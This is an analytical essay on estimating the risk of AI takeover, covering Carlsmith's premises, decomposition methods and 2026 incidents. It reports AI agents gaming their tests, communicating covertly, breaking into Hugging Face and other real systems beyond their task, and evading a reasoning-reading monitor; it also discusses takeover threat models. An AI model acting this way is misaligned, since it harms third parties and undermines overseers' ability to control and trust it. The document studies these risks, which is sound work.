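| Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true, as the chain rule requires.

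Carlsmith gives reasons for most of the numbers. Alignment could be difficult because developers train AI systems by rewarding behaviour they can measure, without directly controlling or understanding the goals that result. Carlsmith puts this at only 40% because training against every visible attempt to seek power might help a lot, ordinary tests should reveal many problems, and companies have legal and commercial reasons not to release something dangerous. The 65% for a high-impact failure takes into account that there would be many developers, some of them careless, but that smaller accidents would probably give people a warning. For disempowerment, Carlsmith argues that $1 trillion of damage is still very far from the end of human control, but that if people had failed to prevent that much damage, the world would be in serious trouble.

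Carlsmith describes the result as unstable. Low-end guesses for every premise give about 1%, and high-end guesses give about 40%. The central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with Carlsmith's mood. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising the overall estimate to more than 10%, but gave no new figures for the separate premises.

### The premises in late 2026

The 5% estimate dates from April 2021, a year and a half before the release of ChatGPT, and two of the six probabilities behind it are now out of date.

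The 65% for feasibility looks too low. Carlsmith lists hacking among the tasks that bring power, and by December 2026 OpenAI's best models could take over the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated company network without help. It's debatable whether these models meet the full definition of an APS system, especially the strategic awareness requirement, but it would be odd to give a 35% chance that nobody will be able to build one in the next 44 years.

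The 80% for incentives also looks too low. Carlsmith's main reason for doubt was that collections of specialised programs, none of them able to plan, might handle most tasks. Instead, the leading developers are competing to build agents, models that plan and act for long periods by themselves.

Treating both premises as certain and keeping the other four numbers the same raises the product from 5% to 9.9%. But the other numbers might change too. One of Carlsmith's reasons for hope about alignment was that researchers might have fifty years to work on it. If APS systems arrive much sooner, the 40% for alignment difficulty should probably rise.

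Evidence from 2026 on alignment difficulty is mixed. OpenAI's tests caught GPT-6.1 Astra's faults before release, much as Carlsmith expected tests and incentives to work. But the model had those faults even though OpenAI had tried to avoid them, and tests miss any fault that a model manages to hide. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents bears on the premise about high-impact failure, but the damage was far below that premise's threshold of $1 trillion. No event has yet tested the disempowerment premise.

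### Which premises could take a base rate

An analyst could find data for the feasibility and incentives steps. For feasibility, they could extrapolate from past progress in AI. For incentives, they could take a set of past technologies that were profitable to build and count how many of them companies built, though the answer would depend on which technologies they chose.

Existing data cover only part of the premise about high-impact failure. Trillion-dollar disasters are rare, but they have happened. Carlsmith cites estimates of about $160 billion for Hurricane Katrina, $770 billion for Chernobyl and $16 trillion for Covid-19 in the United States, and only the last is above the threshold. There are also records of how industries responded to early accidents, which matter because Carlsmith expects warnings before a failure this large. But these records come from a world without APS systems,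 and estimating this premise requires the chance of such a failure given that developers have strong reasons to build APS systems and find it much harder to make safe ones.

The 40% for alignment difficulty could not come from counting past cases. The premise compares how hard it is to build two kinds of system, and in 2021 nobody had built either. Measuring how often today's models misbehave does not provide that comparison. Disempowerment has no past cases either, unless the analyst counts one species displacing another. Freitas-Groff tried this and got very different rates depending on which species were included. The premise also requires the disempowerment to be permanent, which even people who had lived through a takeover could not yet confirm.

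The catastrophe premise depends partly on a moral question. Carlsmith doubts that AI systems would create a good future after taking power, though he considers the possibility that they would, perhaps because intelligent minds tend to converge on the same aims. More observations of AI systems might show what they would do with the world, but not how good that would be.

The two premises that could have base rates, feasibility and incentives, multiply to 52%. The other four, which rest on judgement, reduce this to 5%. Rasmussen's team could show that their guess about ruptured reactor vessels barely affected their total, but Carlsmith can't show this for his guesses, because doubling the 40% for disempowerment doubles the total.

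Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, reports forecasts that the company Good Judgment collected from superforecasters, people with very good records on shorter-term questions. They put high-impact failure at 25%, disempowerment at 5% and catastrophe at 40%, well below Carlsmith's 65%, 40% and 95%. Their overall figure was 1%, but those three numbers multiply to only 0.5%, even if feasibility, incentives and alignment difficulty are all treated as certain. Figures averaged over many people don't have to multiply exactly, but the mismatch suggests that the forecasters did not get their overall figure by multiplying.

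The number of steps is also a choice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) covers much the same argument but separates the claim that AI systems will develop misaligned goals from the claim that they will seek power to achieve them. It also adds a claim that AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Dividing an argument into more steps often changes the probability people assign to it, though it should not.

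### Trump's six stages

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1 in 64, or about 2%. By early 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. At 50% for each of the last two, his chance would have been 25%, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Trump won the nomination that summer.

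Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, used this forecast to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone lists the stages an event must go through, gives each a moderate probability, multiplies them, and concludes that the event is very unlikely. Yudkowsky thinks this method goes wrong in three ways.

The most important error is failing to condition on the earlier stages. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than anyone thought at the start, so the chance of surviving the fifth should be higher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Trump had a 20% chance of being a strong candidate, who would pass each stage 90% of the time, and an 80% chance of being a weak one, who would pass each stage 40% of the time. At the start, the chance of passing any single stage is then Silver's 50%. But the chance of passing all six is 11% rather than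 2%, because a strong candidate would probably pass them all. After four successes, the chance that Trump was strong rises from 20% to 86%, and the chance of passing the last two stages is 72%, close to the market's figure. SaferAI's ransomware model could make the same error when it averages over weak and strong companies.

Knowing the rule isn't enough to avoid the error. Yudkowsky argues that people who imagine four surprising successes change their minds much less than people who see them happen.

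People also avoid probabilities close to 100%. If an event has six stages and each is 98% likely, the event is 89% likely. Someone who puts each stage at only 90%, perhaps to avoid overconfidence, would get 53%. Adding stages lowers the estimate further, so a sceptic who wants a low answer has a reason to add them.

The remaining mistake is the familiar one of leaving out other routes to the same event.

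Carlsmith discusses all three problems in the report. He agrees that 5% is strictly a lower bound, even for takeovers by AI, because it leaves out other routes. Someone might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity without any strong incentive. A system that falls short of the APS definition might also seek power. He would add a percentage point or two for these.

To check whether the number of steps affected the result, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. Carlsmith admits this is weak evidence, because he already knew the six-premise version and its answer. The 80% for incentives may reflect a reluctance to give high probabilities. In a 2022 survey, described below, readers of forums on AI risk gave an average of 97% for a very similar premise, but using 97% would raise the product only to 6%. Failing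 to condition fully on the earlier premises could matter more. If alignment had proved difficult and power-seeking AI had already caused $1 trillion of damage, people would have learned a lot about how badly governments and companies handle the problem, and it is hard to tell whether the 40% for disempowerment accounts for that enough.

### Whether it is a fallacy at all

Yudkowsky's harshest example was an estimate by the programmer Jeff Kaufman of the chance that cryonics works, meaning that doctors could one day revive someone frozen after death. In reply, Kaufman (2016) pointed out in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that every probability in the estimate was already conditional on the earlier steps. Kaufman had also considered other routes and found none that mattered. Reviving the frozen body, instead of scanning the brain and simulating it on a computer, seemed less than 0.1% likely to work.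 Kaufman had wanted cryonics to work and planned to sign up if the estimate came out high enough, so was not a sceptic looking for a low number.

Kaufman accepted the criticism in part, agreeing that it is hard to imagine that several unlikely things have happened and then reason as though they had. The first version of the estimate also included so many categories of "other" failure that together they had a 75% chance of stopping the process.

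Kaufman defended the method with the example of conversion funnels. To estimate how many website visitors will buy something, a company estimates the share who click, the share of those who sign up and the share of those who pay, then multiplies. Kaufman says this works much better than guessing the final share directly. The example supports decomposition in general, but it gives little support to a chain of unmeasured steps, because companies can measure every step of a funnel thousands of times. Readers discussing Yudkowsky's post quoted a more relevant comment from a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that its best forecasters multiplied stages all the time. Many of their questions concerned political events with little data.

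Carlsmith adds that an argument with few premises has the opposite weakness, because people can overlook how many things have to happen. Someone who gives a single probability for "AI takes over" may not notice that it requires that companies deploy dangerous systems, that those systems cause enormous damage, and that every attempt to stop them fails. Fischhoff's participants made a similar mistake when they hardly noticed that branches were missing from a fault tree.

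"Fallacy" is therefore too strong a word for the method itself. Yudkowsky's two examples show that people can make mistakes when they multiply the probabilities of stages, but they are too few to establish how often this happens or whether people would do better by estimating the overall probability directly. Kaufman asked readers for more cases, which is the right way to find out.

### Soares and the things that must go right

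The opposite error makes an event look too likely. An analyst might list ten routes to a disaster, give each a 10% chance, and add them up to get 100%. If the routes are independent, the true figure is 65%, because adding the chances double-counts cases where more than one route occurs. If all ten always occur together because they share a cause, the true figure is 10%. People who are reluctant to give very low probabilities can also make any event look likely by listing enough routes to it.

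Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group on AI risk, thinks Carlsmith's argument has the wrong structure. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (So8res, 2022), Soares argues that catastrophe is the default and that many things must go right to prevent it. Competing developers and governments must leave a careful organisation enough time, researchers must find every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and the organisation that builds the first AGI must be able to tell real solutions from false ones and avoid leaking its methods. Soares puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%.

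In fault-tree terms, Carlsmith puts six conditions for catastrophe under an AND gate, while Soares puts many failures under an OR gate. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* uses these two models as its examples and notes that real disasters usually involve both kinds of gate, as Rasmussen's trees did.

Multiplying the chances of many successes can lead to the same error as in Silver's forecast. Suppose humanity must succeed at ten tasks to survive and has a 60% chance at each. If the tasks are independent, the chance of survival is 0.6%. But suppose there is a 50% chance that people will handle AI competently, which would give them a 95% chance at each task, and that otherwise they would have a 25% chance at each. The average chance for each task is still 60%, but the chance of survival is about 30%.

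Soares anticipates this objection and accepts that the tasks are correlated, mostly through people's general competence. Listing more tasks therefore can't push the chance of survival below the chance that Soares has misjudged human competence. Soares thinks that chance is small, and cites the American government's response to Covid-19 as evidence of how institutions behave even after a clear warning. The estimate of more than 90% depends mainly on this one judgement about competence. Covid-19 is a single case, and an analyst who wanted a base rate would also have to count warnings that institutions acted on, such as the changes to American reactors after Three Mile Island.

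Soares's list also leaves out routes to survival. A commenter called titotal objected that the model relies on an unstated premise that an early misaligned AI would defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, defended the assumption, arguing that human intelligence is poor compared with what machines could achieve. He may be right, but this is another judgement about an event that has never happened, and it corresponds to Carlsmith's 40% estimate for disempowerment.

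The disagreement is less about AND and OR gates than it appears. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares calls the 5% much too low. Soares also gave figures that fit Carlsmith's three-premise version of the argument:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems become feasible by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| Aligning them is much harder | 35% | 95% |
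| Misaligned systems then cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| Product | 4.6% | 77% |

The two columns' results differ by a factor of 17, even though both use an AND gate with the same three conditions. Most of the difference comes from the last two rows, for which neither column has a base rate. The gates may still affect which numbers seem natural. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* suggests that asking how people might avoid a catastrophe leads to lower estimates than asking how they might reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. People can think of many ways to stop a single accident, but when they picture decades of ever more capable systems, they notice that they would have to succeed every time.

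### One number or a range for each step

Carlsmith reached 5% by giving each premise a single probability, though he was unsure of all these numbers. A health economist argued in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a 2022 essay contest, that replacing the numbers with ranges makes the risk look much smaller. The Future Fund, the charitable foundation that ran the contest, put the chance that AGI would lead to catastrophe, if built, at about 15%. The essay's best estimate for a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI was 1.6%.

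The ranges came from a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts. They answered six questions adapted from Carlsmith's premises, all assuming that someone builds AGI. The economist then had a computer pick one person's answer to the first question at random, another person's answer to the second, and so on, and multiply the six. Repeating this 5,000 times gave 5,000 possible values for the risk. Slightly more than half were below 3%, so the economist concluded in the essay that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

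One of the six questions lowers the total for a reason unrelated to safety. It asks for the chance that nobody deliberately tells an AGI to do something catastrophic, and the average answer was 62.5%. The total excludes the other 37.5% because the essay covers only AI that is out of control, even though deliberate misuse could be just as deadly. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* warns that a narrow definition lowers the estimate and that readers may take the lower figure as reassuring.

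The main reason for the low result is statistical, and a small example shows how it works. Suppose a catastrophe needs two links, and the probability of each could be 10%, 50% or 90%, all equally likely. That makes nine equally likely combinations:

| | Second link 10% | Second link 50% | Second link 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First link 10%** | 1% | 5% | 9% |
| **First link 50%** | 5% | 25% | 45% |
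| **First link 90%** | 9% | 45% | 81% |

The median, the middle value of the nine, is 9%, but the mean is 25%. The product is high only when both numbers are high, so most combinations fall below the mean and a few large ones pull it up. With a third link of the same kind, the median would be 4.5% and the mean 12.5%.

The mean is the right answer to the question. If there were 900 worlds, a hundred for each cell of the table, catastrophe would strike in 1 of the hundred in the top left cell, 81 of the hundred in the bottom right, and 225 of the 900 overall. Someone who doesn't know which of these worlds they live in should therefore put the risk at the mean, 25%. Using 50% for each link and ignoring the ranges gives the same result.

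The essay's 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, not a median or an ordinary mean. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the geometric mean for two forecasts is the square root of the product of their odds. For forecasts of 1% and 50%, this average is 9%, while the ordinary mean is 25.5%. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean for combining different people's opinions about one question, but the essay's 5,000 products represent different worlds we might live in. The right average for those is the ordinary mean, which was about 9.6%.

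The economist took the method from a study of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has detected alien civilisations when the galaxy seems likely to hold many. If there is an even chance that the galaxy holds a million other civilisations and an even chance that it holds none, the mean is 500,000, but finding none would be no surprise. The study therefore needed the range of estimates, not just the mean, to work out how likely it is that the number is zero. Carlsmith was estimating the probability of a catastrophe, which the mean already gives.

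A median can mislead, as reversing the argument shows. If the two links in the table are instead things that must go right for people to survive, as in Soares's version, the mean chance of survival is 25% and the median is 9%, so the mean risk is 75% and the median risk is 91%. If each link were known to be exactly 50%, the mean and median risk would both be 75%. Uncertainty about the links therefore lowers the median risk when they lead to catastrophe and raises it when they lead to survival, but doesn't change the mean in either case.

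Ranges are still useful. A 1% risk calls for different policies than an 81% risk, so research that could show which cell of the table is correct would be valuable. The economist recommended more research of this kind, and that advice doesn't depend on the 1.6% figure. But the spread in the survey measures how much 42 people disagree, which may not match how uncertain the risk is.

Critics objected most strongly to treating the six steps as independent. The simulation took each answer from a different person, which removed any correlation between one person's answers. Suppose an optimist gives 10% for all six steps and a pessimist gives 95%. Multiplying each person's own answers gives almost zero for the optimist and 74% for the pessimist, with a mean of 37%. Mixing the two people's answers at random gives a mean of only 2%, because nearly every mixture includes some of the optimist's low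 numbers.

The economist accepted that this was the method's most serious weakness, and reported what happened without the shuffling:

| Calculation from the same survey | Geometric mean of odds | Ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|
| One direct answer about the whole risk | 23.2% | not reported |
| Each person's own six answers, multiplied | 2.3% | 17.3% |
| Answers shuffled between people, then multiplied | 1.6% | about 9.6% |

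Shuffling nearly halved the ordinary mean, from 17.3% to 9.6%. Whether shuffling is a mistake depends on why people's answers are correlated. If pessimists are simply gloomy about everything, shuffling removes some of the effect of their gloom. But the premises may also be connected in the world. A world where alignment is hard may also be one where AI capabilities jump suddenly, leaving little time to stop a takeover, and shuffling would wrongly remove that connection. Carlsmith had noticed a similar problem when trying out ranges for the six premises, because drawing each number separately misses some of the correlations between them.

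In the first column of the table, respondents gave an average of 23% when asked directly, but their six answers multiplied to an average of 2.3%, a tenfold difference. Some of the gap may come from questions that people skipped. The rest is consistent with Yudkowsky's claim that splitting the question into stages lowers people's estimates, but also with the possibility that people asked for a single number overlook how many things have to happen first. There are no past takeovers to compare with the answers, so the survey can't show which estimate is closer to the truth.

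## From the AI agent incidents of 2026 to a catastrophe: a worked calculation

In 2026, AI agents completed some of the early steps towards a takeover. They broke into real computer systems without permission, and in one case the developer took seven months to find out. Nobody can check Carlsmith's 5% estimate against past takeovers, but analysts can treat these incidents as precursors and ask how many more steps each would have needed to become a catastrophe, and how likely those steps were.

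### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 7 OpenAI restarted some cybersecurity tests and launched tens of thousands of AI agents over the following days. Each agent had to attack a practice program through a specific flaw, but the test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks can't be completed that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but on July 8 some began leaving messages where others could read them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 of them took part in an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

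Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. Their written reasoning suggests that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. On July 11 they gained control of some of the company's servers, and by early the next morning they had reached private code and database records. The agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but over 90% of those active on the message board at the time joined in.

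Early on July 12, many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably stopped them but do not identify it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

OpenAI had already had a warning. On June 26 agents had gained administrator access to one of its internal software stores, where they were also leaving messages for each other. An outage on July 4 led OpenAI to investigate, and it switched to a clean copy of the store. After the tests restarted, agents were exchanging messages again within about 20 hours.

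### Claude on real systems

On September 9 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database.

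Something similar happened in the UK AI Security Institute's own tests of Mythos 5, for which the institute had deliberately switched on internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Milder cases followed in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of unintended action, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and accessing data that was behind a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

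### How nuclear regulators score a near miss

Since 1979 the NRC has searched the records of American reactors for incidents that could have damaged the core, and calculated how close each one came. Its analysts take the event tree for the plant, set the failure probability to 1 for everything that failed, and leave the remaining safeguards at their usual failure rates. The result is the probability of core damage given what had already gone wrong. The NRC counts an incident as a precursor if that probability is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

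Suppose a pipe leaks and one of two emergency pumps doesn't start, but the other pump works and the core is safe. If a pump fails once in 100 demands, the incident scores 1 in 100. If the two pumps tend to fail together, the correct score is higher, perhaps 1 in 10.

Scores from several incidents can be used to estimate the rate of core melts even if no core has melted. Suppose that 1,000 reactor-years produced three precursors, with scores of 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000. The scores add up to 0.102 expected melts, or about 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Nearly all of this comes from the worst incident, so the accuracy of the estimate depends mainly on the accuracy of that one score.

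The calculation needs failure rates for the safeguards that held, and a count of reactor-years. Analysts of AI incidents have neither.

### How far the AI incidents went

Suppose four things must happen for an AI agent to cause a catastrophe: the agent commits a serious breach, it goes undetected for long enough to do great damage, it pursues harm on a large scale, and the remaining defences fail.

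| Link | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Claude's four break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Serious breach | Completed | Completed |
| Undetected for long enough | Lasted about two days after agents took control of servers | One incident from January went unnoticed until August |
| Pursuit of large-scale harm | No sign of it; the agents were trying to cheat on a test | No sign of it; the models were trying to finish an exercise |
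| Remaining defences fail | Partly; agents reached private data before losing access | Partly; one model deleted a real company's records |

The seven months in the right-hand column are less alarming than they look. Anthropic was slow to discover what had happened, but each run lasted only about 10 to 34 hours, and no intruder was active between the end of a run and its discovery.

The breach is the only link that the incidents clearly completed. The NRC's question about the later links is how likely they were to follow. An AI developer can investigate this by restarting the model from any point in the record of a run and seeing what it does next, an experiment that is impossible with a reactor accident.

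Anthropic reran an incident in which an internal research model had broken into other organisations' accounts. In the real incident, the model stopped its attack as soon as it concluded in its reasoning that the target was real. In most of the reruns, it continued. An analyst who saw only the original run might have thought the model would reliably stop, when the outcome was probably lucky.

Mythos 5 was harder to stop. When Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

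These are the sort of conditional rates that the precursor method needs, but they measure willingness to cause harm while finishing an assigned task, not how often a model would set out to harm people on a large scale. The 30% also may not carry over to real systems, since the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

The link is even less certain for the Hugging Face attack. Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model that supplied about 95% of the agents, and their agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

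### The missing denominators

The published counts give wildly different rates for misbehaviour by AI agents:

| Count | Rate |
|---|---|
| About 700 attackers among 1,200 OpenAI agents that used the message board | 58% |
| 9 of 43 runs of Mythos 5 at the UK institute | 21% |
| 3 incidents in 141,000 records of Claude runs, in Anthropic's July search | 1 in 47,000 |
| 4 incidents in 481 million records, in its later search | 1 in 120 million |

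The highest rate is about 70 million times the lowest, and none of them is a base rate for breaches by AI agents in general.

The 700 attackers at Hugging Face are better counted as one large incident than as 700 separate trials, because they read the same messages and used each other's discoveries. The British figure comes from a clearer set of trials, but there were only 43 runs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. The figure applies to one model doing one kind of hacking task, with its cybersecurity safeguards off and an open connection to the internet.

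Anthropic's 481 million records have the opposite problem. They include many tests that had nothing to do with hacking, and Anthropic's first automated pass found signs of internet access in only 9.2 million. Counting the rest as chances for a break-in is like counting everyone permitted to handle dangerous pathogens, even those who rarely enter the laboratory.

The 141,000 records in the July search are closer to a useful denominator, because Anthropic selected them from cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. But the search missed some tests with internet access, including the one that contained the fourth incident. All four incidents also came from tests built by the same outside partner. If the partner's mistake made them all possible, they may be better evidence of how often people misconfigure tests than of how often models misbehave.

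The count of incidents is also incomplete. OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training from May, a period that Wijk and colleagues did not investigate. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to search training data automatically, partly to find out how often similar incidents happened during training.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

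Without these rates, a developer has to argue qualitatively about the later links. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) does this for catastrophes that might be caused by a misaligned model, meaning one with aims its developer did not intend. It argues that severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the misalignment it knows about. This argument decomposes a catastrophe into two necessary events, a misaligned model and a failure to stop it, without giving numbers for either.

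Both parts of the argument depend on another claim in the report, that the models are unlikely to be good at secretly evading oversight. If that claim is wrong, Anthropic could have overlooked misalignment and would also be worse at stopping the harm.

Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

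An estimate that is low because a model's abilities are limited has to be redone for every new model. If safeguards were keeping the risk low, some of that protection might carry over to a more capable successor, but limited ability by definition would not.

The review has limits. It was fairly brief, and the reviewers relied entirely on an internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

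### A route with two unknown links

The four links can be joined with invented numbers to find out how much an analyst could learn without knowing all of them. Let the probabilities be:

- 0.3 that an AI system commits a serious breach in a given year
- 0.2 that the breach then goes undetected for long enough
- q that the system, having got that far, pursues large-scale harm
- r that the remaining defences then fail

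By the chain rule:

Risk per year = 0.3 × 0.2 × q × r = 0.06qr

Better records could supply the 0.3 and the 0.2, just as security firms already count ordinary breaches. q and r are the probabilities of steps that have never happened, so they have no base rates. But neither can exceed 1, so the risk by this route is at most 0.3 × 0.2, or 6% a year.

Suppose that an analyst is confident only that q and r each lie between 0.001 and 0.5. The risk is then between

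0.06 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 6 in 100 million

and

0.06 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.5%

The upper figure is 250,000 times the lower. The lower figure corresponds to a catastrophe by this route about once in 17 million years, and the upper to one about every 67 years. More data on breaches would not narrow this gap.

The 6% limit applies to a single year, and a constant risk of 6% a year adds up to 46% over ten years. The limit also treats a year with several breaches like a year with one. There were five serious breaches in 2026, counting the Hugging Face attack and Claude's four break-ins. If each independently had a 0.2 chance of going undetected for long enough, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. That would be the new upper limit for this route, more than ten times the old one, even though the chance of detecting each breach had not changed.

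### Halving the chance of a breach

Some conclusions don't depend on the values of q and r. For example, if a developer halves the chance of a serious breach from 0.3 to 0.15 without changing q or r, the risk by this route also halves, from 0.06qr to 0.03qr.

This is a strong argument for measures against breaches, and developers have introduced some. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic monitor that watches for a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. When the monitor detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the October disclosures also prompted a White House directive for AI companies to secure their systems.

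But the calculation can't show whether such a measure is worth a high price, because halving the risk removes 0.75 percentage points a year at the top of the range and 3 in 100 million a year at the bottom. An analyst can compare two measures that act on this route by the fraction of the risk each removes, but needs q and r to decide how much to spend.

The condition that q and r stay the same may also fail. Suppose that crude attempts account for 25 of the 30 percentage points in the chance of a breach, and skilful attempts for the other 5. After a crude breach that goes undetected, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. After a skilful one it is 1 in 10. The risk by this route is then:

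0.2 × (0.25 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1) = 0.105%

Now suppose a new monitor lowers the chance of a breach by 15 percentage points, but prevents only crude breaches. The chance of a breach halves, while the risk falls only to 0.102%, a reduction of about 3%. A developer that only counted incidents would overestimate this reduction. To avoid that mistake, it would also have to record how sophisticated each attempt was.

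### Routes that nobody has listed

The total risk can be higher than the upper limit for one route. If three other independent routes each had a risk of 2% a year, the total could be as high as 11.5% a year, and that figure would still leave out any routes nobody has thought of.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined but that haven't happened, and those that nobody has imagined. Base rates for whole events cover only the catastrophes that have happened. Decomposition lets us also estimate the probability of those that people have imagined. Carpenter and colleagues argue that we can't assign a probability to the rest until someone has described the event.

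They start from a standard insurance model, in which the total loss X by time t is the sum of the losses Z from each of N events:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

The expected loss per year is the average number of events per year multiplied by the average loss per event. Suppose that a familiar kind of AI failure happens once a year and costs $10 million. An insurer who looks only at the record expects to lose $10 million a year. Suppose there is also a kind of failure that has not happened yet, but that happens once a century on average and costs $10 billion. It adds $100 million a year to the expected loss, so the insurer's figure is too low by a factor of 11, and many decades could pass without any sign of the error.

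Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group should regularly write detailed catastrophe scenarios, and a separate group of insurance underwriters should estimate the probability and cost of each. The US government already does something similar in its terrorism insurance programme, where it asks insurers to estimate their losses from invented attacks. One recent exercise described a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium in Atlanta, and specified the street corner and the wind speed. Carpenter and colleagues argue that such detail can also reduce exaggerated fears, because some scenarios look much less plausible once someone has to specify every step.

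The proposal would probably improve on estimates from past events alone. It adds to the list of known routes but can't show how many are still missing, and Fischhoff's experiment with car mechanics suggests that reviewers would underestimate that number.

The incidents of 2026 suggest how hard the scenario writers' job would be. Anthropic admits that before the break-ins it had never tested a hacking exercise that both lacked a permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether its targets were real. In the Hugging Face attack, which was stranger, the agents already had a way to work out the answers to their tasks, but they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would read their records and disqualify any answer they had got by cheating. OpenAI's scorer did no such check, so they could have got full marks without attacking anyone. To predict this route, an analyst would have had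 to imagine that hundreds of agents would wrongly believe in such a check and break into another company to get round it.

Anthropic's claim in its risk report that its "threat modeling is sufficient" looks too confident. The eight pathways the report considers may well cover most of the risk from misaligned models, but listing them isn't evidence that the list is complete.

Some catastrophes may arise from interacting faults rather than a chain of separate events. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) draws on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, minor faults can interact and cause a disaster even though each part seems to be working. An analyst who checks the parts one by one would therefore find no failures to put in an event tree.

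*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes another route without an initiating event. People could hand over more and more decisions to AI systems until they could no longer realistically take them back. No system would have to break in anywhere, so halving the number of breaches would not reduce the risk from this route.

### Racing as a shared cause

Even for a known route, the value of r depends on how the defences fail together. Suppose that a developer relies on three safeguards: tests before release, monitoring during use, and isolation from outside systems. Each fails 10% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is

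0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

Now suppose that the developer is in a close race with a rival 30% of the time, and that the hurry raises each safeguard's failure rate to 30%. For the average to stay at 10%, each must fail about 1.4% of the time when there is no race. If the safeguards are otherwise independent, the chance that all three fail is

0.3 × 0.3³ + 0.7 × 0.014³ ≈ 0.8%

This is about eight times the probability we would get if the safeguards failed independently, although each safeguard's overall failure rate is the same in both calculations. Almost all of the 0.8% comes from periods of racing. Once one safeguard has failed, there is a 90% chance that a race is on, so the next one fails about 27% of the time instead of 10%. As with backup pumps at a reactor, adding another safeguard of the same kind helps less than it would if failures were independent. A fourth would cut the joint failure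 rate by a factor of about 3 instead of 10.

Racing could also make a breach more likely. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious breach is 60% during a race and about 17% otherwise, which still averages 30%. The chance of a breach followed by the failure of all three safeguards is then about 0.49%. It would be 0.03% if everything were independent, so this one shared cause raises the estimate by a factor of 16.

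The numbers are again invented, and the evidence that competition weakens AI safeguards is mixed.

Other shared causes are better documented. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the earlier break-ins, it found that a type that reads a model's reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's reasoning repeatedly stated that nothing was real, and the monitor relied on those statements and detected no harm. The faulty reasoning that accompanied the attack would therefore also have made this safeguard fail. Multiplying the model's failure rate by the monitor's would ignore this connection. The other monitors did better, and Anthropic found that its new system for blocking actions as they happen caught this kind of behaviour reliably.

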